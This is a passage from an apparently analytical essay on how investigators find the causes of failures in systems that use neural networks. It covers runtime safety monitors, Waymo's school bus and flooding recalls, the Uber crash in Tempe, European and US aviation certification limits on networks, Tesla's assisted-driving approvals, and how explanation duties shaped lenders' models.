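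Most of the difficulty is in that assumption. It requires that a safe action always exists and leads to a state where another safe action exists. A car behind a lorry can satisfy this by keeping its distance. But if a child runs out from between parked cars five metres ahead, the car may have no safe action left, however well the monitor works. The car could avoid such situations only by driving past every parked car at walking pace.

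Bansal and colleagues also let the monitor use lane positions from a neural network, which would help it ignore obstacles outside the car's path. Safety standards normally forbid a trusted component from relying on such outputs, but the researchers derive conditions under which this does not weaken the original guarantee, partly by requiring engineers to map the dependencies between functions. Lane detection is a good candidate because it does not depend on the obstacle detector. Investigators should still check the lane data after a crash, since a misplaced lane could make a real obstacle look irrelevant.

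A more skilful fallback would be less cautious, but it would also be harder to verify in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues instead check the fallback's plans during operation. The system accepts a new command only if it also has a plan that would keep it safe afterwards. Otherwise, it follows the last plan that passed. The fallback can therefore be a neural network too. In simulations, groups of F-16s never collided under this design, although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The check still needs an accurate model of how the aircraft move and accurate positions for the other aircraft.

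Some uses have no safe fallback. If a monitor rejects the output of a network that looks for tumours, reporting the scan as clear could miss a cancer, and reporting it as suspicious could lead to a needless biopsy. The hospital can pass the scan to a radiologist, but then the patient's safety depends on the radiologist rather than on a verified limit.

### How an inquiry changes

After an accident with a hybrid system, investigators can first check whether the limits held. The log should show what data the monitor received, what the network commanded and when the fallback took over.

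If the system crossed a limit, either a trusted component failed or an assumption behind the proof was false. The monitor's code might have contained a reversed comparison, as in the first version of the umbrella crash, or the brakes might have been weaker than the engineers assumed. Investigators can find such causes with the usual methods, without examining the network's weights.

If every limit held and somebody was still hurt, the limits were wrong or incomplete. For example, a car might hit a person lying in the road because the firm had accepted a guarantee that covered only taller objects. This faulty requirement is a process cause. The firm can lower the speed or add a sensor, then use the same kind of proof to show that the new limit covers the accident.

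The network's mistake would still be one of the causes. A firm with good limits may be tempted to ignore such mistakes because most do no harm. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error every 10,000 kilometres and the monitor fails to catch one in 1,000. If the two fail independently, the car crashes once every 10 million kilometres. If retraining makes the network's dangerous errors ten times as frequent, the rate rises to one crash per million kilometres, even though the proof about the monitor still holds. Hobbs and colleagues accordingly present run-time assurance as an addition to confidence in the main controller, not a substitute for it. The firm could notice the increase in errors within days by counting how often the fallback takes over, and each takeover gives investigators a failure to study in which nobody was hurt.

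## Whether a stated cause leads to a fix that works

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo found a module-level cause for some of the incidents in which its cars illegally passed stopped school buses, and changed the software to remove it. Its cars have passed more stopped school buses since. Federal filings describe both the cause and what followed, so the case can be used to test whether finding a module-level cause leads to a fix that works.

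### The cause Waymo found

Waymo gave its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted on 10 December. Its cars have features that keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The features had not caused this problem before the release.

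The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove past it. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events, found the behaviour and wrote a software change. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release the change ahead of the normal schedule, and every affected car received it between 5 and 17 November.

NHTSA was investigating during the same weeks, having opened its inquiry on 17 October because of a media report about a car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency knew of only that one incident but thought earlier ones likely, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).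 Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall eight days later.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reported no collisions. Waymo owned the cars and had already updated them, so the recall did not change how they drove.

Waymo left the form's "Description of the cause" box empty and gave its account of the cause in the description of the defect. Anyone who searched recall reports by the cause box would wrongly conclude that Waymo had not given one.

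Waymo gave a module-level cause and part of a process cause. It identified the release that introduced the fault, but did not explain why testing before that release missed it or why the new prediction method went wrong around school buses. If a neural network made the predictions, explaining that error would require an internal cause. Waymo could have given the same account whether or not a network was involved, which is a large part of why such an account appeals to a company that uses many networks.

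Waymo could give this account because its software calculates intermediate results that engineers can interpret. One part predicts what the bus will do, and the software also determines whether the car is in the way and whether it should move. If the logs record these results, engineers can see where an encounter went wrong. They can also replay it with the old prediction method and everything else unchanged. If the car then stays where it is, the new method was necessary for the failure and so passes NASA's basic test for a cause. Waymo has not described its tests in this detail.

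Waymo says its new software no longer prioritises getting out of a vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. This is a sensible repair because removing any necessary condition should prevent the effect, so the fix should work however badly the software predicts the bus's intentions. But it can work only if the car recognises that the signals are on. Waymo's description also does not mention correcting the prediction method, so bad predictions might still cause other mistakes.

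### The violations that followed

By the time of Topka's email, the Austin school district in Texas had documented 19 violations. Most came before the software update, although *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) places all 19 after it. The district said that five had followed a letter from Waymo dated 5 November, the day the update began to reach cars, and some of those five may have involved cars that did not have it yet. Later violations are harder to explain by a delay in receiving the update. *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* (Posky) cites a CBS News report of a 20th citation by 1 December, and *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (School Transportation News) reports that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January.

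The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating the Austin incidents and has published a preliminary account of one, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the clear, dry morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was driving towards a bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up students. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

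This was a different failure from the one in the recall. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car had determined it was in the bus's way, so the November fix would have been irrelevant. At least three things seem to have been necessary for the failure: the software requested help, the worker gave the wrong answer, and the car acted on it. Waymo could work on any of the three, for instance by having the car wait for a second opinion before it passes anything that might be a school bus. Retraining the workers would be easier, but it is the kind of repair the hospital made after its surgeon implanted the wrong lens. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

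On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall's remedy is adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, about three quarters of those Waymo owns (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). NHTSA wrote that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. NHTSA will also try to establish what caused the later incidents (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

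A query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA also opens queries about mechanical repairs. In *Information Request ID RQ26001-01* (2026), it asked General Motors about V8 engines that had reportedly failed after the repair in an earlier recall. Even when engineers can take an engine apart and inspect the broken part, they may still replace the wrong one.

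NHTSA marked its total count of Waymo school bus incidents as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. Without that count, outsiders cannot tell how well the fix worked, because the August release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 afterwards. If the 30 were spread over 36 weeks of school, the rate fell from 2.2 a week to 0.8, which would be a considerable improvement. If they all happened in the 15 or so school weeks before the end of March, the rate was 2 a week and the fix achieved almost nothing. If the fleet was growing, either result would be somewhat better than it looks, since more cars meet more buses.

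Waymo's reply could be good evidence that its cars now behave properly. In January, its chief safety officer said that the cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). If the number is 3,000, then 20 weeks of school without a violation would mean 60,000 encounters, and by the rule of three the true violation rate would be below one in 20,000. But citations undercount violations, because somebody has to see or film the car. The event of 22 September, for example, did not lead to a citation. Waymo also did not specify in its reply which improvements it meant. If the citations stopped because of changes it made after the recall, the recall's remedy was not enough.

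### What the later incidents could mean

The cause Waymo stated may have been incomplete. The new prediction method may have led cars to pass buses through more than one mechanism, and the fix may have blocked only one of them. For example, a car might start moving because it wrongly expected a bus to pull away, without ever determining that it was in the way.

Another possibility is that the later incidents had separate causes, as the one on 12 January appears to have had. Waymo's chronology gives some reason to believe this. Its engineers found the fault while studying "increased rates" of cars passing buses with their stop arms out, which implies that some cars had done so before the rise. The August release cannot have caused those earlier passes, so removing the fault would at best have returned the rate to its earlier level. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school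 bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it said only that the software issue had "contributed" to the incidents. The district's 19 violations also outnumber the 12 citations that Waymo attributed to the fault, though the two counts are not directly comparable because some violations may not have led to a citation.

The fix may also have been faulty. The new priority might not have taken effect in every situation it was meant for, or a later release might have undone it. Waymo had already seen a release make a harmless feature harmful.

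Engineers could help tell these explanations apart by running the fixed software on replays of the encounters from September to November and by reading the logs of the later incidents.

| Explanation | Old encounters, replayed with the fix | Logs of the later incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete cause | Car stays put | The same prediction error leads to a pass by another route |
| Separate causes | Car stays put | No such error, but perhaps unrecognised signals or wrong remote advice |
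| Faulty fix | Car sometimes drives on | Car determines that it is in the way and moves, despite the new priority |

The replays should cover every release since November, because a fix can work in one version and fail in the next. Engineers could also rerun the later incidents with the prediction method from before August. If some of the passes disappear, the method that replaced it was still a cause of those. The results may well be mixed, with a few incidents in each row, and NHTSA would then want the count for each. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked for much of the necessary material, such as video and planned paths, but only for the incidents known at that time.

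None of these tests requires anyone to look inside a network. That changes if many of the later cars failed to recognise that a bus's signals were on. As with the pedestrian under the umbrella, investigators would know which component had failed but not which other buses it would fail on.

### Acting before the cause is known

Waymo's next two recalls were over failures that it understood less well when it first acted. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars, again empty, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, Waymo describes this behaviour but does not explain why the cars slow down instead of stopping. The car had detected the water, so the fault was presumably in how the software responded to it.

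Without waiting to find out, Waymo began the same day to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, using weather controls and changes to its maps. It decided on a recall four days later, while it was still developing a final remedy. The restriction in effect narrowed the cars' operational design domain. Such a restriction prevents harm whatever the cause turns out to be, provided the company can predict where the water will be. It also takes the cars out of service on some wet days, so Waymo still had a reason to look for a proper repair.

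NHTSA's reply suggests that it considers a description of the remedy essential, but not a stated cause. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency told Waymo to file an amended report because Waymo had not described the final remedy. NHTSA did not mention that Waymo had again left the cause box blank.

The other recall concerned construction zones on freeways. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures that included making the cars more aware of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. This time, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address what it called the "root causes" (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall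 Report 26E035*, 2026).

Waymo reported that the cars had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise a construction zone. This may mean that different cars failed for different reasons, or that Waymo could not always tell which reason applied. The new software addresses both and also slows a car down when it might be in a construction zone, which helps in either case. Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June. The earlier school bus remedy, as described, centred on one priority, along with unspecified "other enhancements". When engineers are unsure which of two causes applies, fixing both and limiting the damage from any third cause seems wiser than waiting for certainty.

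### What investigators recovered in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier movement, so it could not tell that she was steadily crossing into the car's path. Its designers had also made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software recognised the emergency, a one-second delay meant to prevent needless braking used up most of the remaining time.

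The safety driver had been looking at a phone, and the NTSB named this failure to watch the road as the main part of the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor supervision of drivers among the contributing factors.

The changing labels show how useful a readable intermediate result can be. They made it possible to see that discarding Herzberg's earlier movement was a mistake without knowing why the classifier kept changing its output. Uber changed the software to keep that history when a label changes, and removed the delay. A car with these repairs could brake in time even if its classifier still changed labels. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, long before its cars had driven enough for their safety record to show whether the repairs worked.

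### What a single network would hide

An end-to-end system uses one neural network to turn camera images into steering and speed. If such a network had driven the cars in Waymo's school bus incidents, each log would show that the car slowed down, stopped and then moved off. Investigators could not tell from this whether the network had recognised the bus, expected it to pull away or treated the car as blocking the bus, because the network would not have to represent any of these separately.

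With a single network, investigators could still trace the problem to the August release by replaying the September encounters with the old network and the new one. But training can change every weight, so they could say only that one network had replaced another. With modules, they can replace one part at a time until the behaviour changes. With a single network in the Tempe crash, they could still have found the one-second delay if it was ordinary code outside the network, but they might have had no sequence of labels to show what had gone wrong before it.

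The repair would also be different for an end-to-end network, which has no separate priority that engineers can reverse. They would probably add examples of cars waiting for school buses and retrain the network, with the usual risk of new errors. They would also have to be careful about where the examples came from, because five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, and a network trained on recordings of ordinary traffic could learn to do the same.

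Engineers can recover some of the information lost when an end-to-end network replaces separate modules. They can train the network to report the objects it detects and the paths it predicts alongside its driving commands. But a school bus it reports may not be what determined the car's speed, and cars that explain their decisions in words have the same problem. Engineers can also edit the scene, for example by folding in the bus's stop arm, to see whether the car behaves differently. They can also use activation patching, which may eventually reveal more than a module's output does. These methods take more work than reading a log, and their results need more testing before anyone can rely on them. Outsiders also depend on what the company discloses, and Tesla, which uses end-to-end networks, has kept its explanations of crashes out of public files.

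Supporters of end-to-end systems could reply that modules helped cause the school bus failure. The features for keeping out of a bus's way were harmless until engineers changed the predictions the software used with them. If Waymo had trained prediction and driving together, the driving might have adjusted to the new predictions. This is plausible, and joint training may well prevent some failures. But it would also make the remaining failures harder to trace, so a company would need failures to drop enough to make up for understanding each one less well.

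Whether people can read what passes between the parts of a system matters more than how many networks it has. Investigators gain little from having two modules if the modules exchange only long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. A single concept-bottleneck network that had to score "school bus, signals on" before choosing a speed would give investigators much of what they need, unless that score was wrong.

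## Whether the requirements keep neural networks out

Tesla sells cars that use an end-to-end driving network, which investigators would find harder to examine than the software in Waymo's recalls. European aviation regulators, by contrast, do not yet allow even a tiny network to perform the most safety-critical functions. Both industries investigate failures, so a duty to find causes cannot by itself explain the difference. It may depend more on when regulators ask for evidence. They may exclude networks where a firm must document its design in detail before approval, and accept them where approval rests on performance and questions about causes come later.

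### Europe's limit on critical aircraft functions

EASA wrote in its March 2024 concept paper that it would at first accept AI components only if they contained nothing graded A or B, the two highest design assurance levels. It also excluded the top two levels of the separate four-level scale for air traffic management software. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers also can't give a network a lower grade just because it is one part of a larger system.

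EASA gave two reasons why it would accept a neural network at level C but not at level B. It had little experience with such systems in operation, and some of its objectives had no accepted method of compliance at the highest levels. Neither reason concerns finding causes after an accident. Investigators look for causes whatever the level of the component that failed, so the need to find causes cannot explain the limit.

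One of EASA's harder objectives requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds", and a research project has been looking for practical ways to meet it. A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network can do on new cases than on the cases it was trained on. A simple textbook version is

error on new cases ≤ error in training + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of training examples, N is the number of different networks that training could have produced, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The formula requires independent examples that come from the same conditions as the new cases.

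A network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each could take 2³²⁰⁰⁰ forms. With a million training examples and a δ of 5%, the bound adds about 10.5 percentage points to this network's training error. For a network with a million weights, it adds 333 points, which makes it useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Researchers have found much tighter bounds for some networks, but aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours allows almost no error.

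The limit on levels A and B remains in EASA's latest finished guidance because the third issue of the concept paper is still a proposal. The draft industry standard that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in August 2025 also goes no higher than level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the drafting committee, which includes regulators, had not agreed on guidance for levels A or B.

EASA has loosened its position on training methods. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it would initially accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct answer. But the second issue of the concept paper contains some objectives for unsupervised learning, in which a model learns patterns from examples without answers. NPA 2025-07 covers both methods, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports, and the proposed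 third issue adds reinforcement learning. Training must still take place offline, because the NPA would not allow safety-related systems to learn in operation.

The proposed third issue could also weaken the limit at level B. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the issue's opening chapters, EASA proposes to give credit for a "net safety benefit", which would let developers work to an assurance level one step below the usual one if their AI system demonstrably made flying safer overall. A function that would normally need level B might then need only level C, the highest level that EASA now accepts for networks. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, so networks would still be excluded from level A. The proposal also allows "shadow operations", in which a system gathers real-world data before anyone relies on it, and these could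 supply some of the operating experience that EASA lacks.

### A network that recommends cruising altitudes

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has worked from individual applications, whereas EASA began with general guidance. The FAA's best-documented case is Recommended Cruise Level, a function from the avionics supplier Collins Aerospace that suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, explain that the company deliberately chose a function of low criticality. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

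Collins gave the FAA a paper describing the network's design and operational design domain, the training data and how the company had collected them, the training procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, which the FAA uses to settle new certification questions case by case. The agreement covers several of the FAA's equipment standards. The network still had to meet the usual requirements for its level.

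Nothing in this account suggests that Collins had to explain what the network computes internally. Its engineers could also presumably run the original algorithm on as many flights as they liked and compare its answers with the network's. If the network recommended a poor altitude in service, they could run the algorithm on the same inputs to see whether the network or the algorithm was at fault. The makers of a pedestrian detector lack this advantage because they have no such algorithm for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian.

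The case counts against a simple version of the timing hypothesis. Collins had to document its design before approval, and the FAA still accepted the network. This seems to have been possible because a developer can produce the amount of evidence that a level D function needs.

Europe has made less progress on approvals so far. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of the year. Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first use would likely be systems that warn pilots of a possible runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. But the paper that EASA presented to Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026 lists its recent guidance, proposals and research without mentioning an approved product. It describes AI that assists aircrew as something the industry is exploring. Ryan reported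 that developers demonstrated cockpit systems at an EASA event in Cologne that same month.

### Arguing for a network at level A

Some researchers are working on what a level A approval might require. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) warn that existing certification standards may not be adequate for systems that use machine learning. The FAA sponsored their report, but it is not FAA policy. The researchers invented a system that keeps an aircraft in the middle of the runway after touchdown, and assigned it to level A to test their safety argument on a demanding case. Neural networks use images from cameras on the nose and both wings to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. An autopilot then steers.

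The argument has to establish three properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative route to approval for software that does not suit the usual standards:

- *Intent*: the requirements correctly describe what the system should do.
- *Correctness*: the system meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions.
- *Innocuity*: anything in the system that the requirements did not call for does no unacceptable harm.

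Innocuity is likely to be the hardest to show for a neural network, because engineers cannot link the network's weights to requirements. The argument would therefore have to rely more on the surrounding design, such as limits that keep a wrong estimate from steering the aircraft off the runway.

Paul and colleagues had earlier made a similar argument for a level D system. They consider the new results promising but acknowledge that the approach needs more work before it is robust and practical. Their report shows that researchers have not ruled out neural networks at level A, but no regulator has yet accepted such an argument for a real level A system.

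### The turn to knowledge-based AI

Requirements can also influence which kind of AI a firm chooses. EASA's 2024 concept paper says that aviation's high safety standards push "certain applicants" towards knowledge-based AI, which reasons from facts and rules written by people. This is the most direct evidence from a regulator that its requirements steer firms away from neural networks.

The effect may be small. EASA gives no number of applicants and says most of the applications it receives still use machine learning. It also attributes the change to safety standards in general, so the remark is not evidence that firms were worried about having to explain an accident. Still, the 2024 paper covered only machine learning and had no objectives for the technique these applicants were moving towards. They evidently thought a system with readable rules would be easier to get approved, even without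 guidance written for it.

Knowledge-based systems may not avoid the new requirements for long, because EASA's proposed third issue covers them too. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA distinguishes them from ordinary rule-based programs because a reasoning engine draws inferences that nobody wrote down in advance. A knowledge base also cannot find a runway in a camera image, so some applicants will probably combine one with a neural network. EASA calls such combinations hybrid AI and includes them in its plans.

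### Assisted driving in Europe, China and the United States

Carmakers use neural networks for much more demanding tasks than recommending an altitude. Tesla's end-to-end system, sold for years as Full Self-Driving, steers, brakes and handles junctions in city traffic while a driver supervises.

In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved the system under UN Regulation 171, an international rule for driver-assistance systems. Nearly a dozen other countries have followed with national approvals, according to Faisal's *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (2026). For the approval to apply across the EU, a committee of member states must agree, and it has discussed the application twice without voting. AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026) reports that a French official has said France will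 vote in favour on 15 December.

The Dutch approval would be a good test of the timing hypothesis if outsiders knew whether RDW had relied on how Tesla built and trained the network or mainly on how the car drove. But RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, according to Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. Performance was part of Tesla's case. Reuters reported, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that Tesla exaggerated the system's safety record, claiming it was ten times safer than human drivers, and used the figures to try to persuade European regulators.

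RDW has since approved a tighter limit on the system's speed. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that the system could originally exceed the speed limit by up to 50% and that Tesla asked to reduce this to 10%. On a 50 km/h street, the system's maximum speed would fall from 75 to 55 km/h. A regulator can check a rule like this on a test track without knowing how the network chooses a speed.

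In China, Tesla launched a less advanced version in February 2025 but soon suspended it pending regulatory approval. It began a wider release on 4 December 2026. Before that, it had been able to offer only motorway functions. BYD and brands backed by Huawei already sold cars with assisted driving for city streets. Their systems may use different designs, but since they were on sale, Chinese regulators probably did not object to learned driving software in general.

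The Chinese release is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it constantly. TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) cautions that the release does not show that Tesla has the broader approval its chief executive, Elon Musk, hopes to obtain this month. In August, China's industry ministry announced the country's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, which take over more of the driver's job, as China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road in some conditions but must take over when asked. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within its operational design domain.

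Drivers in the United States already had Tesla's city driving features while the company was seeking permission in Europe and China. Waymo also runs driverless cars in the United States. NHTSA demanded causes after these systems were on the road, and the public cannot always read the answers. Popa describes two fatal crashes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona, in which a Tesla with a driver-assistance system engaged stopped in a live motorway lane and another vehicle hit it from behind. In its reports to the regulator, Tesla blacked out the account of each crash, the software version and whether the system was within its operating area. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a neural network caused either car to stop.

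### What else could explain the pattern

The table compares the main cases on the points that might explain why some regulators admit networks and others do not.

| Case | Can a person step in? | What the network would replace | Evidence before use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft function at level A or B | Sometimes | Often ordinary software | Detailed records of design and learning | EASA does not yet accept networks |
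| Collins altitude adviser, level D | Yes, the pilot decides | A slower algorithm | Design, training and test evidence | FAA accepted the method of compliance |
| Tesla in Europe | Yes, the driver supervises | A human driver | Dutch safety review, now sealed | About a dozen national approvals |
| Tesla in China | Yes, the driver supervises | A human driver | Regulatory approval | Release began in December 2026 |
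| Waymo in the United States | Remote staff can advise | A human driver | Waymo's own safety case | In service |

The timing hypothesis fits the first and last rows well. The most critical aircraft functions need the most design evidence and use no neural networks, while Waymo judges its own releases and answers NHTSA's questions after release. But these two rows also differ in almost every other respect.

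Human supervision does not explain the pattern. Waymo's cars operate without a driver, so regulators do not always insist on one. In aviation, having a person present is not necessarily enough to get a network approved either. EASA treats a system's authority and its criticality separately, and notes in its concept paper that a system that only assists a pilot can still be safety-critical. If wrong information could lead a pilot into a catastrophe before anyone noticed, the system would be graded as highly critical even though the pilot was formally in charge. Supervision helped Collins because a pilot can easily ignore a bad altitude recommendation.

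Severity explains more. At an average of 30 mph, the US road death rate is about one death every three million hours of driving, so a network that matched human drivers would miss aviation's target by a factor of about 300. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because a single aircraft failure can kill hundreds of people, which is also why aviation sets such a strict target.

Severity is probably also why aviation demands so much design evidence, since testing alone cannot show that a system meets such a strict target. With a large fleet of cars, regulators can judge some outcomes within months. The timing hypothesis may therefore describe a real pattern without identifying its cause. Even if EASA dropped its demands for design evidence at level A, applicants would still need that evidence to show that a network met the target.

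Some of the difference in adoption may also reflect how much each industry needs networks, regardless of what its regulators require. An aircraft maker gains little by replacing reliable flight software with a network that is harder to certify. Collins, for example, mainly saved computing power. Carmakers need networks to recognise pedestrians, so they have a much stronger reason to seek approval.

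Evidence from more sectors would help. Nuclear operators and medical device makers must look for causes after certain failures, but the wording of those rules does not show how willing regulators are to approve a neural network in the first place. A report on the website of Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, includes a diagram of the "lack of traceability of design intent" in systems that use AI. Aircraft certification faces the same problem, so nuclear regulators would probably be similarly cautious about using AI in a reactor's most critical safety functions.

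The FAA and EASA may eventually provide a better comparison, because they approve the same kinds of aircraft and face the same consequences if one fails. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the planned industry standard focuses on how developers make a network and not enough on the finished product. It wants applicants to set requirements for the trained model, such as its expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input and behaviour outside the operational design domain. If demands for design evidence are what keep networks out, the FAA should accept networks at higher levels sooner than EASA does. It has not clearly done so yet, since its plan also starts with low-risk functions at level D.

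## Whether the requirements change what gets researched and built

Even where regulators accept neural networks, a duty to find causes could change which systems firms build and what they study. A firm that has to explain a failure could fund interpretability research, as supporters of mandatory explanations hope, but it can also respond in other ways, several of which cost less.

### The choices open to a firm

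If a regulator orders the maker of the car in the umbrella crash to explain why its detector missed the man, the firm has at least six options.

| Response | What the firm does | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in interpretability | Looks for the internal cause | Years of research that may fail |
| Switch model | Replaces the network with something readable | Lost accuracy, which is severe for camera images |
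| Add a verified limit | Has LiDAR and a trusted monitor stop the car | More hardware and some needless stops |
| Restrict the use | Keeps its cars off the road on wet evenings | Lost revenue |
| Give a weak explanation | Submits a convincing picture it has not tested | A penalty if the regulator finds out |
| Keep the explanation secret | Files it as confidential | Public distrust |

Of these responses, only explaining the failure adds much to our knowledge of how networks work internally. But a weak explanation doesn't protect anyone, and a verified limit or a restriction may protect pedestrians as well as a good explanation would.

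Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying the “Right” Level of Explanation in a Given Situation*, list seven kinds of cost that explanations create. These include losing accuracy, storing records of decisions, exposing trade secrets, helping people game the system and reaching the market later. They expect explanations to have high benefits for image recognition in a self-driving car, where an explanation could help find the cause of a crash. But much of that benefit goes to other road users, while the firm bears most of the costs.

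Penalties can correct this only if the regulator is likely enough to notice a bad answer. Suppose an honest inquiry costs $20 million and a weak explanation costs almost nothing. NHTSA's maximum penalty for a related series of violations is about $139 million, so the weak explanation is cheaper on average unless the firm's chance of paying the full amount is above roughly 14%.

Courts can impose larger sums. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025) reports that a jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system and ordered it to pay over $200 million. But liability can discourage a firm from investigating, because victims' lawyers may obtain whatever its engineers write down.

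The accuracy a firm would lose by switching models varies even more than the penalties. On FICO's loan data, a readable model did as well as a neural network, so a lender could comply by switching, with almost no loss of accuracy. A carmaker has no readable model that can find pedestrians in camera images. The same rule could lead the two firms to respond quite differently.

### What credit law did to lenders' models

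Since the 1970s, US federal law has required lenders to tell applicants the "principal reasons" for refusing them credit. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on explanation rules, because lenders also use statistical models for tasks where they don't have to give reasons.

*The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021), a study by the US non-profit FinRegLab that drew partly on interviews, found that lenders had used machine learning to detect fraud for decades but had been slower to use it to decide who gets a loan. Concerns about explaining complex models affected lenders' choices at every stage, from development to monitoring.

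Other differences between lending and fraud detection complicate the comparison. Lending decisions are also subject to discrimination law, and supervisors expect banks to show that their models rest on sound relationships in the data. A fraud detector's mistakes may also matter less, since a customer can often get a blocked payment released with a phone call. FinRegLab attributes the slow adoption to both business and regulatory factors.

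The law also did not keep machine learning out of lending. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that machine learning models were deciding hundreds of thousands of credit applications every week by 2023. In the 2021 study, adoption was furthest ahead in credit cards and unsecured personal loans. Amodei gave mortgage lending as his example of a legal barrier, but the duty to give reasons applies to credit cards too, so it cannot by itself explain why some kinds of lending adopted machine learning before others.

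The duty probably did change the type of model lenders used. Some lenders limited a model's complexity in advance, some added explanations afterwards, and some did both. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) reports that the law led the credit bureaus Experian and Equifax to work on models that produce clearer reasons. In *Machine Learning for Real-World Credit Risk*, an undated article, Experian expected US regulators to become comfortable with boosted trees sooner than with neural networks, which it described as "long sets of cryptic numbers". But nobody can read a full set of boosted trees either, so lenders may have moved to models that are easier to defend without gaining much understanding of them.

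Explanations added afterwards often use SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. Suppose an applicant's missed payments alone would lower a score by 30 points and high debt alone by 10, but the two together lower it by 60. SHAP averages over the orders in which the inputs could be added:

missed payments = (30 + 50) / 2 = 40

high debt = (10 + 30) / 2 = 20

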